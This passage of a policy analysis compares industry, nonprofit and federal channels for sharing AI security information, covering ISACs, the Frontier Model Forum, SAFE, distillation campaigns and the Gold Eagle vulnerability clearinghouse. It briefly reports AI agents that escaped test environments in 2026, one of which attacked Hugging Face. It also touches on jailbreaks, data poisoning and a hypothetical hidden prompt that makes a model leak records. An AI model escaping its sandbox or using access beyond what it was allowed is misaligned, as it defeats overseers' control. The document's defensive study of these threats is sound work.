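FS-ISAC has an AI Risk Working Group of AI and security specialists from its member firms. In early 2024 the group published six papers. According to FutureCIO, their subjects range from using AI in defense to judging the companies that sell generative AI. One paper covers adversarial AI, meaning attempts to fool or corrupt AI systems, so the finance center has worked on attacks on AI as well as attacks using it. FS-ISAC (2025) says the group followed up in March 2025 with a paper on the problems financial firms should expect as they adopt AI.

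FS-ISAC also reacted quickly when AI models became good at finding software flaws. Its *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), dated April 19, warned that new models could find weaknesses and chain them into working attacks, and that the industry's usual assumptions about managing such weaknesses "no longer hold". FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* later added lessons from member institutions that had access to frontier models. So some banks passed on what they learned from the newest models to the rest of the industry without an AI-ISAC.

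The advisories, however, are general guidance on how a bank can prepare, and FS-ISAC released the April one to the public. They differ from a confidential warning that a particular attacker is using a particular trick this week. FS-ISAC may send its members such warnings about AI, but outsiders would not normally see them.

IT-ISAC's main forum for AI is its AI special interest group, which meets every other Wednesday, according to IT-ISAC's *Special Interest Groups*. An earlier IT-ISAC flyer listed monthly meetings, which suggests that interest has grown. The group is for companies that want to protect themselves from AI threats or are adopting AI. IT-ISAC's description of the group presents AI as a tool that automates attacks and improves defenses, and does not mention protecting models. IT-ISAC's groups for data centers and semiconductor companies are closer to the AI industry's own security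 problems, because they cover the buildings and chips that developers depend on.

### Which AI developers belong to IT-ISAC

IBM trains its own family of models, called Granite. IT-ISAC's *Board of Directors* lists it among the Gold members, alongside Intel, AT&T, BAE Systems and Cargill. ServiceNow, a business software company that has also released models, had a director on the 2024 list.

IT-ISAC's 2024 list of directors has nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft, the best-known frontier developers. Microsoft helped found the center, along with IBM, Intel, Oracle, Cisco and others, according to *All Together Now* (Gair, 2001). Any of the five developers may be a member, because a company can join at a lower level without a seat on the board, and the 26 companies on the list were fewer than a fifth of the membership. But the list suggests that frontier developers had little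 part in running IT-ISAC, at least in 2024.

Some developers work with ISACs in other ways. FS-ISAC has a Critical Providers Program for companies that much of the financial industry depends on, and it names Google Cloud as one of them. These suppliers give members information about threats and can contact them directly during an incident. According to Silicon UK, Google Cloud has also joined four sharing groups run by the Global Resilience Federation, a nonprofit network, including groups for manufacturers and electric utilities. Google Cloud would bring its knowledge of cloud security to these groups, though it is unclear how much information they get from the people who build and protect Google's models.

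The rules and the price don't seem to keep frontier developers out of IT-ISAC. A company that sells access to a chatbot provides an information technology service, and it can easily afford the $25,000. If these companies have mostly stayed away, they may not expect to learn much from the other members, or may not want to share much with them. Supporters of a new center need to explain why developers would behave differently there.

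### What the centers' history shows about trust

ISAC leaders' best argument for their own organizations is that members already trust them. At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, representatives of the health, finance and retail centers discussed how AI might affect that trust. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality center worried that automated analysis would produce lower-quality alerts and that members would stop relying on them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. She also worried that once an AI system had processed a report, members could no longer tell where the information came from or how it had been handled. John Denning, FS-ISAC's security chief, said trust becomes valuable when members act on it, and that his center therefore concentrates on advice they can put into practice.

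Denise Anderson recalled on this panel that visible names had encouraged FS-ISAC's members to share. This makes sense if sharing is a long-running exchange of favors. In the economic models that predict free riding, each firm decides how much to share with no future dealings to consider. But members of an ISAC deal with each other for years, so a bank that only takes information can lose the others' goodwill, provided they can see what it contributes. Algeier told HostingAdvice that he wants more members but thinks a group can get too big, because people stop knowing who they are sharing with.

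The help that members gave the small Midwestern bank in 2012 fits this explanation. The hackers had used denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that customers can't get through. Anderson told the audience that "one day that could be you on the ropes", meaning that members help each other partly as insurance.

#### Why the anecdotes prove only so much

These stories show that competitors in an ISAC sometimes help each other at their own expense, which is more than the simplest models predict, but they don't show how often this happens. Anderson did not say how much sharing increased, and she said the center had also made sharing easier, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from making names visible. We also don't hear about banks that asked for help and got none.

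The 2012 case was also easy because anyone could see that the small bank's website was offline, and the bank had done nothing embarrassing. The banks that sent staff gave up some working hours but, as far as Anderson's account shows, revealed nothing about their own weaknesses. By contrast, a frontier developer that discovered spies in its network would have to decide whether to tell its closest competitors how the spies got in.

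Anonymity would probably protect a company that trains frontier models less than it protects a bank. When one of 5,000 members reports a fraudulent email, nobody can guess which one it was. If only a few companies train frontier models, the details of a break-in could easily reveal the victim.

Better evidence would show whether membership reduces the number of breaches or the damage they do. The simplest study would compare ISAC members with similar companies outside, but companies that join probably already care more about security and have larger security teams. Membership may also help a company notice break-ins it would otherwise have missed, so its recorded breaches could rise even as its security improved. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by following companies before and after they join and looking at how quickly they block threats the center has warned about.

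The numbers that IT-ISAC publishes mostly measure activity. It says that it has more than 250 playbooks describing how particular attackers operate, and that its ransomware tracker contains over 10,000 reports. It also tells prospective members that they get more than $100,000 worth of benefits a year on average. That figure measures the value of services, not the cost of breaches avoided.

FS-ISAC's growth is somewhat stronger evidence. Membership is voluntary, and its revenue grew almost tenfold in twelve years, so members presumably find it useful. But some may join to reassure their supervisors, and the industry's spending on security was growing anyway. The growth in revenue also doesn't show that the center makes its members safer.

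### How far the objection goes

IT-ISAC's case is strong for attacks that use AI, since the sector centers can handle most of them like any other attack. A separate AI-ISAC would need copies of the reports that banks already send to FS-ISAC, and banks' security teams would have another feed to read, which would be especially tiresome for small companies. The April advisory suggests that existing centers can also give useful general advice about software flaws found by AI, although getting those flaws fixed also involves the software's makers.

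The case for using existing centers is much weaker for attacks on AI. IT-ISAC's response to the Action Plan discusses "AI-driven" and "AI-based" threats but not stolen model weights or poisoned training data. Its comparison with phishing also doesn't hold for these attacks, because AI, unlike phishing, has an industry of legitimate companies that could join a center and report thefts from their own networks. Those companies hold most of the evidence about attacks on their models. If few of them take part in IT-ISAC, its analysts can't connect an intrusion at one developer with a similar one at another, however good their channels are.

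The finance center is a partial exception because banks run AI systems of their own. They can see attempts to trick a customer service chatbot, and the working group has written a paper on adversarial AI. But if the weakness is in a model rented from a developer, a bank sees only its own small part of the attack.

The ISACs could reasonably reply that they can bring the developers in. IT-ISAC's semiconductor group admits only companies that design or make chips, write chip design software, or build chipmaking machines. IT-ISAC could set up a similar closed group for AI developers, with stricter confidentiality rules than those in its standard agreement. That would be much quicker than founding an organization, and if the developers did not join, the government would have lost very little.

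Existing centers could also carry warnings from developers to everyone else. FS-ISAC already lets widely used suppliers send information and advice to the whole financial industry during an incident. If a developer found that attackers were hiding instructions in messages to its model, it could use the same arrangement to warn thousands of banks at once. The National Council of ISACs, which connects the centers for different industries, could pass the warning on to those serving hospitals, water utilities and other sectors. This would work only if every center had someone who understood the problem well enough to explain it to members.

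Anderson, who also chairs the council, said in March that it was considering a cross-sector AI working group. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the group would exchange information and good practices on using AI responsibly. It could grow into a place where centers compare reports of attacks on AI, but that would go beyond its reported purpose, and the council would need to involve developers.

The government would still have a role. In the International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments and companies work together on these risks, partly because the effects cross sectors and companies have limited incentives of their own to manage cyber risk well. Either a closer partnership with the existing centers or a new center could meet that recommendation.

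IT-ISAC makes a convincing case against building a second system to warn banks and hospitals about attacks that use AI. But its proposal for handling attacks on AI depends on companies, few of which seem to take part in IT-ISAC now. They might join if it offered them a closed group of their own, but they could also decide to share information only with each other.

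## Exchanges run by the AI industry

Six leading AI developers have already joined an agreement to share security information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, the nonprofit that sent comments to the White House before the Action Plan. The six, all members of the Forum, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, argued in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his written testimony to a House subcommittee, that building on trusted relationships like these would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions.

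### Why developers might do it better

The main argument for a private exchange is that developers hold most of the evidence about attacks on their models, usually in their records of who used a model and what they asked it. Engineers at two companies who see the same attack technique can compare evidence directly, and they need less explanation than most government analysts would.

Developers have also moved sooner than the government. The Forum's members signed their agreement in March 2025, four months before the White House proposed the AI-ISAC. By February 2026, when Andersen was describing a draft memo, the Forum was reporting that its members had used the agreement. But the Forum has had the job of setting up information sharing since its launch in July 2023, so even this small group took 20 months to agree on terms.

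Companies may also tell a private body things they would not tell an agency. Slides by the Frontier Model Forum distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a regulator within a set time after an event. A developer that fears an investigation has good reason to keep the two separate, especially now that the president's AI task force has warned companies about failing to take responsibility. Meserole also asked for clear rules on when the public could see information that companies voluntarily give agencies.

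The separation is partial, because members may still share information with the government directly. A May brief on information sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes developers voluntarily telling regulators about a new capability or an emerging threat.

### Four private exchanges

Of these four exchanges, only the Forum's agreement is built around the frontier developers. The others are a program at the nonprofit research organization MITRE, a proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and a group that used the name AI-ISAC before the White House did.

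| Exchange | Who takes part | What they share | Visible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six frontier developers | Model vulnerabilities, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | General progress reports without figures |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Trusted contributors, including companies that use AI | Attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use | A submission portal, alongside a public catalog of attack techniques |
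| SAFE | Open to contributions; an alliance of more than 120 organizations backs it | Security incidents and near misses | A draft proposal |
| The earlier private AI-ISAC | Government bodies and companies | Threats involving AI of any kind | Regular reports to members |

#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information. One covers weaknesses in models, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Another covers attempts to manipulate a model or access it without authorization, including the indicators that an ordinary ISAC would collect.

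The third category, "capabilities of concern", covers signs that a developer's own model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, or that it can act with little human control. Sharing centers for banks have no real equivalent. If one company's new model has one of these capabilities, its competitors' next models may well have it too, and an early warning would give those companies time to prepare safeguards.

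Before the agreement, the Forum practiced sharing material that companies were already publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on how attackers used its models, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew about them. The agreement extends this sharing to confidential information. It is voluntary, and at first only member companies could receive the shared information.

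In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts (requests about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker) and to build datasets for testing how models respond. The update does not give the number of reports, name the companies that contributed, or describe an attack that a warning helped stop. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published collection of jailbreaks would help attackers. A count of reports would reveal much less and would let outsiders see whether companies use the agreement regularly.

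#### MITRE

MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). It designed the program with CVE, its public list of known software flaws, in mind. Trusted contributors use a web portal to submit and receive anonymized reports about real incidents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the MITRE unit responsible for the program, says useful details include which part of the AI system was affected, who was using it, what the victim knows about the attacker, and how the victim noticed the incident. The reports follow an existing standard for security data, so companies should be able to combine them with other threat information.

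The program belongs to a larger project that builds on ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of ways to attack AI systems. In May 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) thanked 16 organizations for their work on the phase that was ending. They included five banks, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, Siemens, Verizon and several security companies. Microsoft was the only Forum member among them. MITRE therefore works with some of the AI users that the Forum lacks, but with few of the developers who could explain what went wrong inside a model. The center also described new ways for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies for ATLAS. These are useful, but they don't show how many companies have reported an incident.

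#### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for SAFE on August 4, 2026, eight days after the alliance launched. The alliance had grown to more than 120 organizations, and SecurityWeek names Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat among those leading the effort. Under the draft, a company would report an incident confidentially, SAFE would notify any other affected organizations, and experts would review everything from the model to the people supervising it. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and advice for others to use. Muncaster reports that the organizers invited the wider community to help write the guidelines.

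SAFE would also collect near misses, which may be its most useful feature. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when an AI agent uses access it should not have had, there is often no software patch to issue and no malicious file to search for. An agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails will probably never make the news, but another company running a similar agent would want to know what the agent tried. Aviation and medicine have long collected reports of near misses for similar reasons.

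Companies may be reluctant to report events that nobody else knows about. The draft proposes keeping reports confidential and focusing on learning, without blame or enforcement. This removes some of the reasons not to report, but a company would still have to trust a group with more than 120 backers to keep its reports confidential.

#### The earlier private AI-ISAC

The earlier private AI-ISAC launched at the Kennedy Space Center and had ties to the International Association of Certified ISAOs, which is based there. It recruited government bodies and companies as members and accepted individual volunteers. Sidney Pearl, who had just become its executive director, described the group in the Redefining CyberSecurity Podcast episode *How the Newly-Formed AI-ISAC is Protecting Businesses from Emerging Cybersecurity Threats*.

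Pearl planned to help the sector centers understand AI threats and explain them to their own members. He did not want to replace the centers, but he thought many would struggle with a subject as broad as AI. His staff used software, including AI, to gather information, and analysts checked it before it went out in daily to weekly reports. Members could contribute too. Pearl would not give much detail about the group's methods.

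It is unclear whether the group still operates. Cybersecurity Dive described the federal center as the first to serve a technology, which suggests that Pearl's group had never become well known.

### Distillation as a test of sharing between competitors

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and some let customers do it too. They object when a competitor uses fake accounts to collect millions of answers and trains a rival model on them. The competitor can get these answers by asking the model questions, without breaking into a network or stealing the weights.

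#### Why one developer sees only part of a campaign

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. A single request, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, often looked harmless. Anthropic recognized a campaign when tens of thousands of similar requests arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

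The companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed ordinary customers' requests with the distillation traffic, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. These resellers also sell access to other developers' models, so Anthropic could help OpenAI or Google find the same people by sharing an internet address or payment method it has linked to a campaign, much as banks share indicators with each other.

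When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A working group that meets every two weeks would be too slow to share details like that, though it could discuss general methods of detection.

#### Whether developers pooled their evidence

AI companies have pooled at least some of their information about distillation campaigns, partly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it identify who was behind some of the campaigns. It said it was also sharing indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, but it did not name a channel. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing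 information through the Forum to detect distillation.

Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for this. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a version of the same story, reported that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, states that the three companies announced the plan themselves. The more cautious account in Bloomberg and The Star is safer to rely on. None of these accounts describes what the companies exchanged or how often.

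In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the three federal agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign.

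The agencies advised developers to detect suspicious patterns of use, subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, and set up intelligence sharing between organizations. The last recommendation came five months after Bloomberg's report. The agencies may have thought the Forum's exchange was too narrow, since they wanted to connect developers with cloud platforms and the resellers that offer many companies' models through one service. They also listed Grok among the targets, whose developer, Elon Musk's AI company, was not among the Forum's six members in June.

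The advisory cannot replace an exchange. The agencies labeled it TLP:CLEAR, so anyone can read it, including the accused companies. Account details that would help a developer block an ongoing campaign have to be shared more privately.

#### What the case shows about results

Distillation continued after the developers began working together. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The earliest activity was in the first week of July. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic had named seven months earlier. Anthropic's evidence may have helped OpenAI recognize the later campaign, or OpenAI may have found it alone.

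In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected from Claude by around 90 to 99%. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* offered lessons for the rest of the industry. Publishing such lessons also helps companies outside the Forum, but it gives distillers some idea of the defenses they face.

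The Forum could measure what sharing adds without exposing any company's methods. It could publish how many campaigns members found because of a tip from another member, and how long the other members took to block a network after the first one detected it.

Distillation is also an unusually easy case for cooperation. A cheap copy of one American model can take customers from all the American developers, and US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs them billions of dollars in profit a year. The culprits are foreign competitors, and a developer that reports a campaign looks like a victim. In economic models, firms share least when one can profit from another's misfortune. A developer whose model weights have been stolen is much closer to that position. So the Forum's work on distillation is evidence that fierce competitors can cooperate, but we can't infer from it whether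 they would report their own worst failures.

### Who is left out

The AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 would have been a harder test of the Forum's agreement. It covers models' ability to act autonomously, so OpenAI could have warned the other members about its agent long before it told the public, and perhaps it did. But the agreement imposes no duty to share, and there is no public evidence that members used it for this. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agent attacked, is not a Forum member, so it could not have counted on a warning through the Forum even if members had received one.

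Hugging Face instead helped start the Open Secure AI Alliance. It had tried to analyze the attack with the leading closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. It then switched to an open model from Z.AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). Two months later, Z.AI was one of the six companies in the federal advisory on distillation. Members of one exchange may therefore rely on tools from a company that another exchange treats as a threat.

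This difference is partly commercial. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies have been warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that closed-model developers stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. A startup that builds open models might reasonably hesitate to rely on these companies for security warnings. It might also worry that Forum members would label its legitimate use of their models as distillation and tell each other so. There is no evidence that the Forum has done this, and the Forum says its procedures ensure that members comply with antitrust law, but outsiders cannot check how members use the information they receive.

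The organizers' plans would partly address the membership problem. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with nonmembers, starting with other frontier developers. SAFE's draft would apply the same procedures to open and closed systems and prevent any one company from controlling the findings. Even if both plans succeed, an agent failure reported to one exchange might not reach companies in the other unless the organizers connect the two.

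Infrastructure operators have the least access to the Forum's exchange. If a developer discovered the hidden-sentence attack from the earlier example, it could warn five competitors through the Forum, but not the bank and the water utility that use the model, because they aren't members. The developer could contact its own customers, and might have to, but it might not know which other companies have built the model into products that a utility has bought.

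Meserole told Congress that the Forum's channel complements the work of the ISACs, and he wants existing channels to carry more information about frontier models. The Forum has also said it will set up further channels to governments and others "as needed". A regular link between the Forum and the National Council of ISACs would be an easy way to start. FDD considers the developers' cooperation a strong first step, but it wants more government oversight and faster work by the administration on the AI-ISAC. Antitrust uncertainty could limit either approach. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill to reduce it.

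Private exchanges seem best suited to problems that developers share and can fix themselves, such as fake accounts and jailbreaks that work on several models. They are much less useful for warning the people who run hospitals or power grids.

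## A federal clearinghouse or fusion center

On July 14, 2026, the White House opened Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and tries to get them fixed. AI models had begun to find flaws faster than people could check and repair them. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, were under particular strain because many of their developers are volunteers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that these developers felt overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports, some of them startlingly accurate.

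### What the president ordered

President Trump called for the clearinghouse on June 2 in Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives it three jobs. It should coordinate the search for software flaws so that companies and agencies don't duplicate each other's scans. It should find flaws itself and confirm that they are real. It should also help decide which flaws to fix first and distribute the patches that fix them.

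The Treasury Department leads the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The order gave Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse, which opened 12 days late. The order gives no reason for choosing Treasury, but Cybersecurity Dive notes that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws.

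Companies take part voluntarily, and the clause gives no agency the power to require them to report or fix flaws. The administration did not name the participants at the launch, though Anthropic had said it would join. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told reporters that developers of open-source AI models were also taking part, according to Claims Journal.

Gold Eagle differs from an ISAC in how it handles reports as well as in who owns it. An ISAC sends most reports to its members, whereas a clearinghouse must report an unpatched flaw to the right vendor and keep it from almost everyone else. Gold Eagle also accepts reports from anyone, while an ISAC has a closed membership.

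### From a bug report to a patch

Suppose a security company has an AI model examine software that city governments use. The model identifies hundreds of possible flaws, including the payroll bug from the earlier example.

A company that finds software flaws can report them through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs with the government. The institute's CERT Coordination Center has helped researchers and software makers deal with flaws for decades. The center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product's name and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker would need, and the tools that found the flaw. It also asks for a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works. Reporters may use a pseudonym and can tell the center not to give their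 contact details to the vendor.

Descriptions of the next step vary. According to the law firm Steptoe, reports enter through VINCE and then go to Gold Eagle for sorting. CISA's August 14 fact sheet puts Gold Eagle before VINCE, as software that screens large numbers of AI-assisted reports. Reports that meet the requirements then open cases in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Officials seem to use the name Gold Eagle for both the whole clearinghouse and its screening software.

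In either version, the software has to check that each flaw is real, because AI models sometimes report bugs that don't exist. It also has to remove duplicates. If three companies run similar models on the payroll program, they may all find the same mistake, and the program's maker should only have to read one report about it.

The remaining flaws need to be ranked. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyze and prioritize reports before they reached the CERT Coordination Center. The payroll bug would presumably rank high if many cities used the program and attackers could exploit it without a password. It should rank even higher if intelligence agencies knew that a criminal group was attacking city governments.

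The center can then start coordinated disclosure, in which it tells the vendor privately and normally waits for a fix before warning the public. At the launch, a senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government would work together on repairs. They could patch an open-source program themselves, but the vendor would probably have to patch a commercial payroll program, since outsiders usually can't see the source code.

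Finally, the patch has to reach the cities. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to share information about flaws without leaking it, according to The Record. The cities also have to install the patch, and a small city may have nobody available to test it before the next payday. A water utility may be unable to patch an old control system and need advice on other ways to protect it.

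This procedure may already have changed. CISA planned to launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, and to require it for all reports to CISA after November 17. The CERT Coordination Center told users they could still use the older platform to contact the center. The notice does not explain how Gold Eagle would fit in. If CISA now handles cases directly, the clearinghouse can rely less on researchers' trust in Carnegie Mellon.

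#### Published results

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritizing flaws, but it gave no numbers. A limited search of later coverage, through early December, found none, though the agencies may have published some.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped." A count of reports would not be enough, because AI can generate as many as anyone wants. More useful measures would be the share of reports that were real, how long vendors took to fix the flaws, and how many infrastructure operators installed the patches.

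### Whether the government needed to step in

Several companies had started similar projects before Gold Eagle had been running for a month. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. The Linux Foundation created Akrites with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and the software security company Chainguard launched Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Akrites and Athena focus on open-source software, also a Gold Eagle priority.

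Alex Stamos, the chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, sees no need for the government to join in. "The private sector is doing a great job here," Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive. He would rather the government rehire CISA's staff and rebuild the agency's relationships with companies, because Congress gave CISA the job of warning people about flaws. Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy work at Homeland Security, also questioned why the government had not put more resources into existing channels. IT-ISAC made much the same objection to the AI-ISAC.

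CISA replies that it helps run the clearinghouse and that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts without replacing them. In a statement quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, it calls Gold Eagle "a powerful additional source of vulnerability reporting at scale." That partly answers Stamos, since CISA's own disclosure program continues. But it leaves open what happens when one person reports a flaw to Akrites and another reports the same flaw to Gold Eagle. Two teams could write competing patches, or each could leave the work to the other. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects the projects to work out "some flowchart about who you tell in what order."

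Moussouris and Lorenc think Gold Eagle could be useful, but neither expects much from coordinated scanning. Moussouris said that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent" and that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks the government could more realistically stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's work.

Moussouris and Lorenc partly disagree about validation. Moussouris sees value in a clearinghouse that confirms flaws, removes duplicates and passes the fixes to everyone affected. Lorenc calls the worry about false reports "probably a bit outdated," because companies have become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. If Lorenc is right, the screening that CISA emphasized in August will become less valuable as the models improve. Removing duplicates would still save work, since better models will presumably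 find many of the same flaws.

The experts were most hopeful about the government's role at the end of the process. Lorenc said it was "a really important role for the government" to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. His company runs one of the private projects, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for a federal one. Agencies also know things that Chainguard and the Linux Foundation don't, such as which industries interest foreign spies. They can use this to tell a software maker which confirmed flaws to fix first.

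Speed matters because attackers can use AI to turn a new flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information would be especially valuable to local governments and other small operators that can't investigate flaws themselves. Gold Eagle therefore seems likely to help most by ranking flaws and getting advice to operators, but officials launched it before they had finished its system for distributing information.

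### Who runs it and what it stores

Moussouris argues that disclosure depends on trust, and that researchers and vendors trust the CERT Coordination Center and CISA. She says Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships." Treasury does have relationships with banks, which might help if banks supply many of the early reports.

However, Treasury also includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many of the largest banks. FS-ISAC mostly keeps regulators out of its channels, but a bank that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle has to trust Treasury to keep the report from regulators in the same department. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) relayed a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that such reports could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

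*Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline in late November after an intruder got into part of them. Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, cited the breach as a reason to doubt that the administration's financial regulators take cyber threats seriously. The breach is weak evidence about Gold Eagle, whose intake platform is at Carnegie Mellon, not on the breached network, but it won't reassure companies that already doubt whether Treasury should be in charge.

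A shortage of analysts could be a bigger problem. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough of them, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The institute proposes automating the sorting, which should help with large numbers of wrong or repeated reports. Automation helps less with coordination, such as persuading forty vendors that use the same flawed component to release their patches on the same day.

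Critics also worry about keeping so many unpatched flaws in one place. A thief who broke into the database could learn how to attack many products at once, which Moussouris called "the bug jackpot." The Congressional Research Service made a similar point about concentrating sensitive cyber data in federal systems. A stolen report is much less useful once everyone has installed the patch, so the danger depends on how quickly the center works. The shortage of analysts would therefore delay repairs and make a theft more damaging.

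Lorenc predicts that most researchers will continue to report flaws directly to software makers. If so, Gold Eagle would receive only a small share of flaws, which would limit both what a thief could steal from it and its benefit to everyone else. Moussouris advised the government to start with a limited set of software and build up capacity deliberately, which would also keep the number of stored flaws small.

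### How much of the AI-ISAC's job it does

The Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share information about threats and left vulnerability sharing to existing channels. Gold Eagle is closer to the vulnerability sharing, although it handles flaws in all kinds of software, not only in AI systems.

| What someone wants to report | Does Gold Eagle handle it? |
|---|---|
| A payroll bug that an AI model found | Yes, this is its main purpose |
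| An AI-written email sent to a bank | No, unless the attack reveals a software flaw |
| Spies in an AI developer's network | No, CISA directs active incidents to other channels |
| A hidden sentence that makes a model leak records | Unclear |
| A new model that could help someone make a biological weapon | No, this isn't a software flaw |

The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) summarizes CISA's guidance, which treats reporting an AI-found flaw as separate from reporting an attack in progress. Companies should continue to report attacks through existing channels. If the spies got in through a flaw in ordinary software, the developer could report that flaw to Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse would then help get the flaw patched, but it would not be the place to warn other developers about the spies.

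The hidden sentence is a harder case. The executive order refers only to "software vulnerabilities," and neither the order nor the launch announcement makes clear whether a weakness in a model's behavior counts. Someone could enter a model's name and version in the reporting form, but to fix the weakness, the developer might have to retrain the model or add a filter. The same sentence might also work on three competitors' models that share no code. Analysts used to ordinary bugs would need different tests to confirm the problem and decide when it was fixed.

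The Congressional Research Service describes the clearinghouse more broadly, as a place to centralize information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The White House also promised "threat and remediation information" for defenders. These phrases leave officials some room to expand Gold Eagle, but the tasks listed in the order are limited to finding and fixing software flaws.

National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump signed on June 5, comes closer to dealing with attacks on AI developers. It directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this work could include sharing information. It might give developers a contact in government when they suspect a foreign intelligence service of an attack, but it isn't a forum where companies and infrastructure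 operators compare reports.

Gold Eagle therefore covers one important part of what people expect from an AI-ISAC. It has also started to bring AI developers and infrastructure companies together, which any new center would have to do, and the government could later add a separate channel for reporting model flaws. Accepting reports of intrusions would be a larger change, because those reports need to reach other possible victims within hours, and the people filing them would want firm limits on which agencies could read them.

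### A fusion center for classified threats

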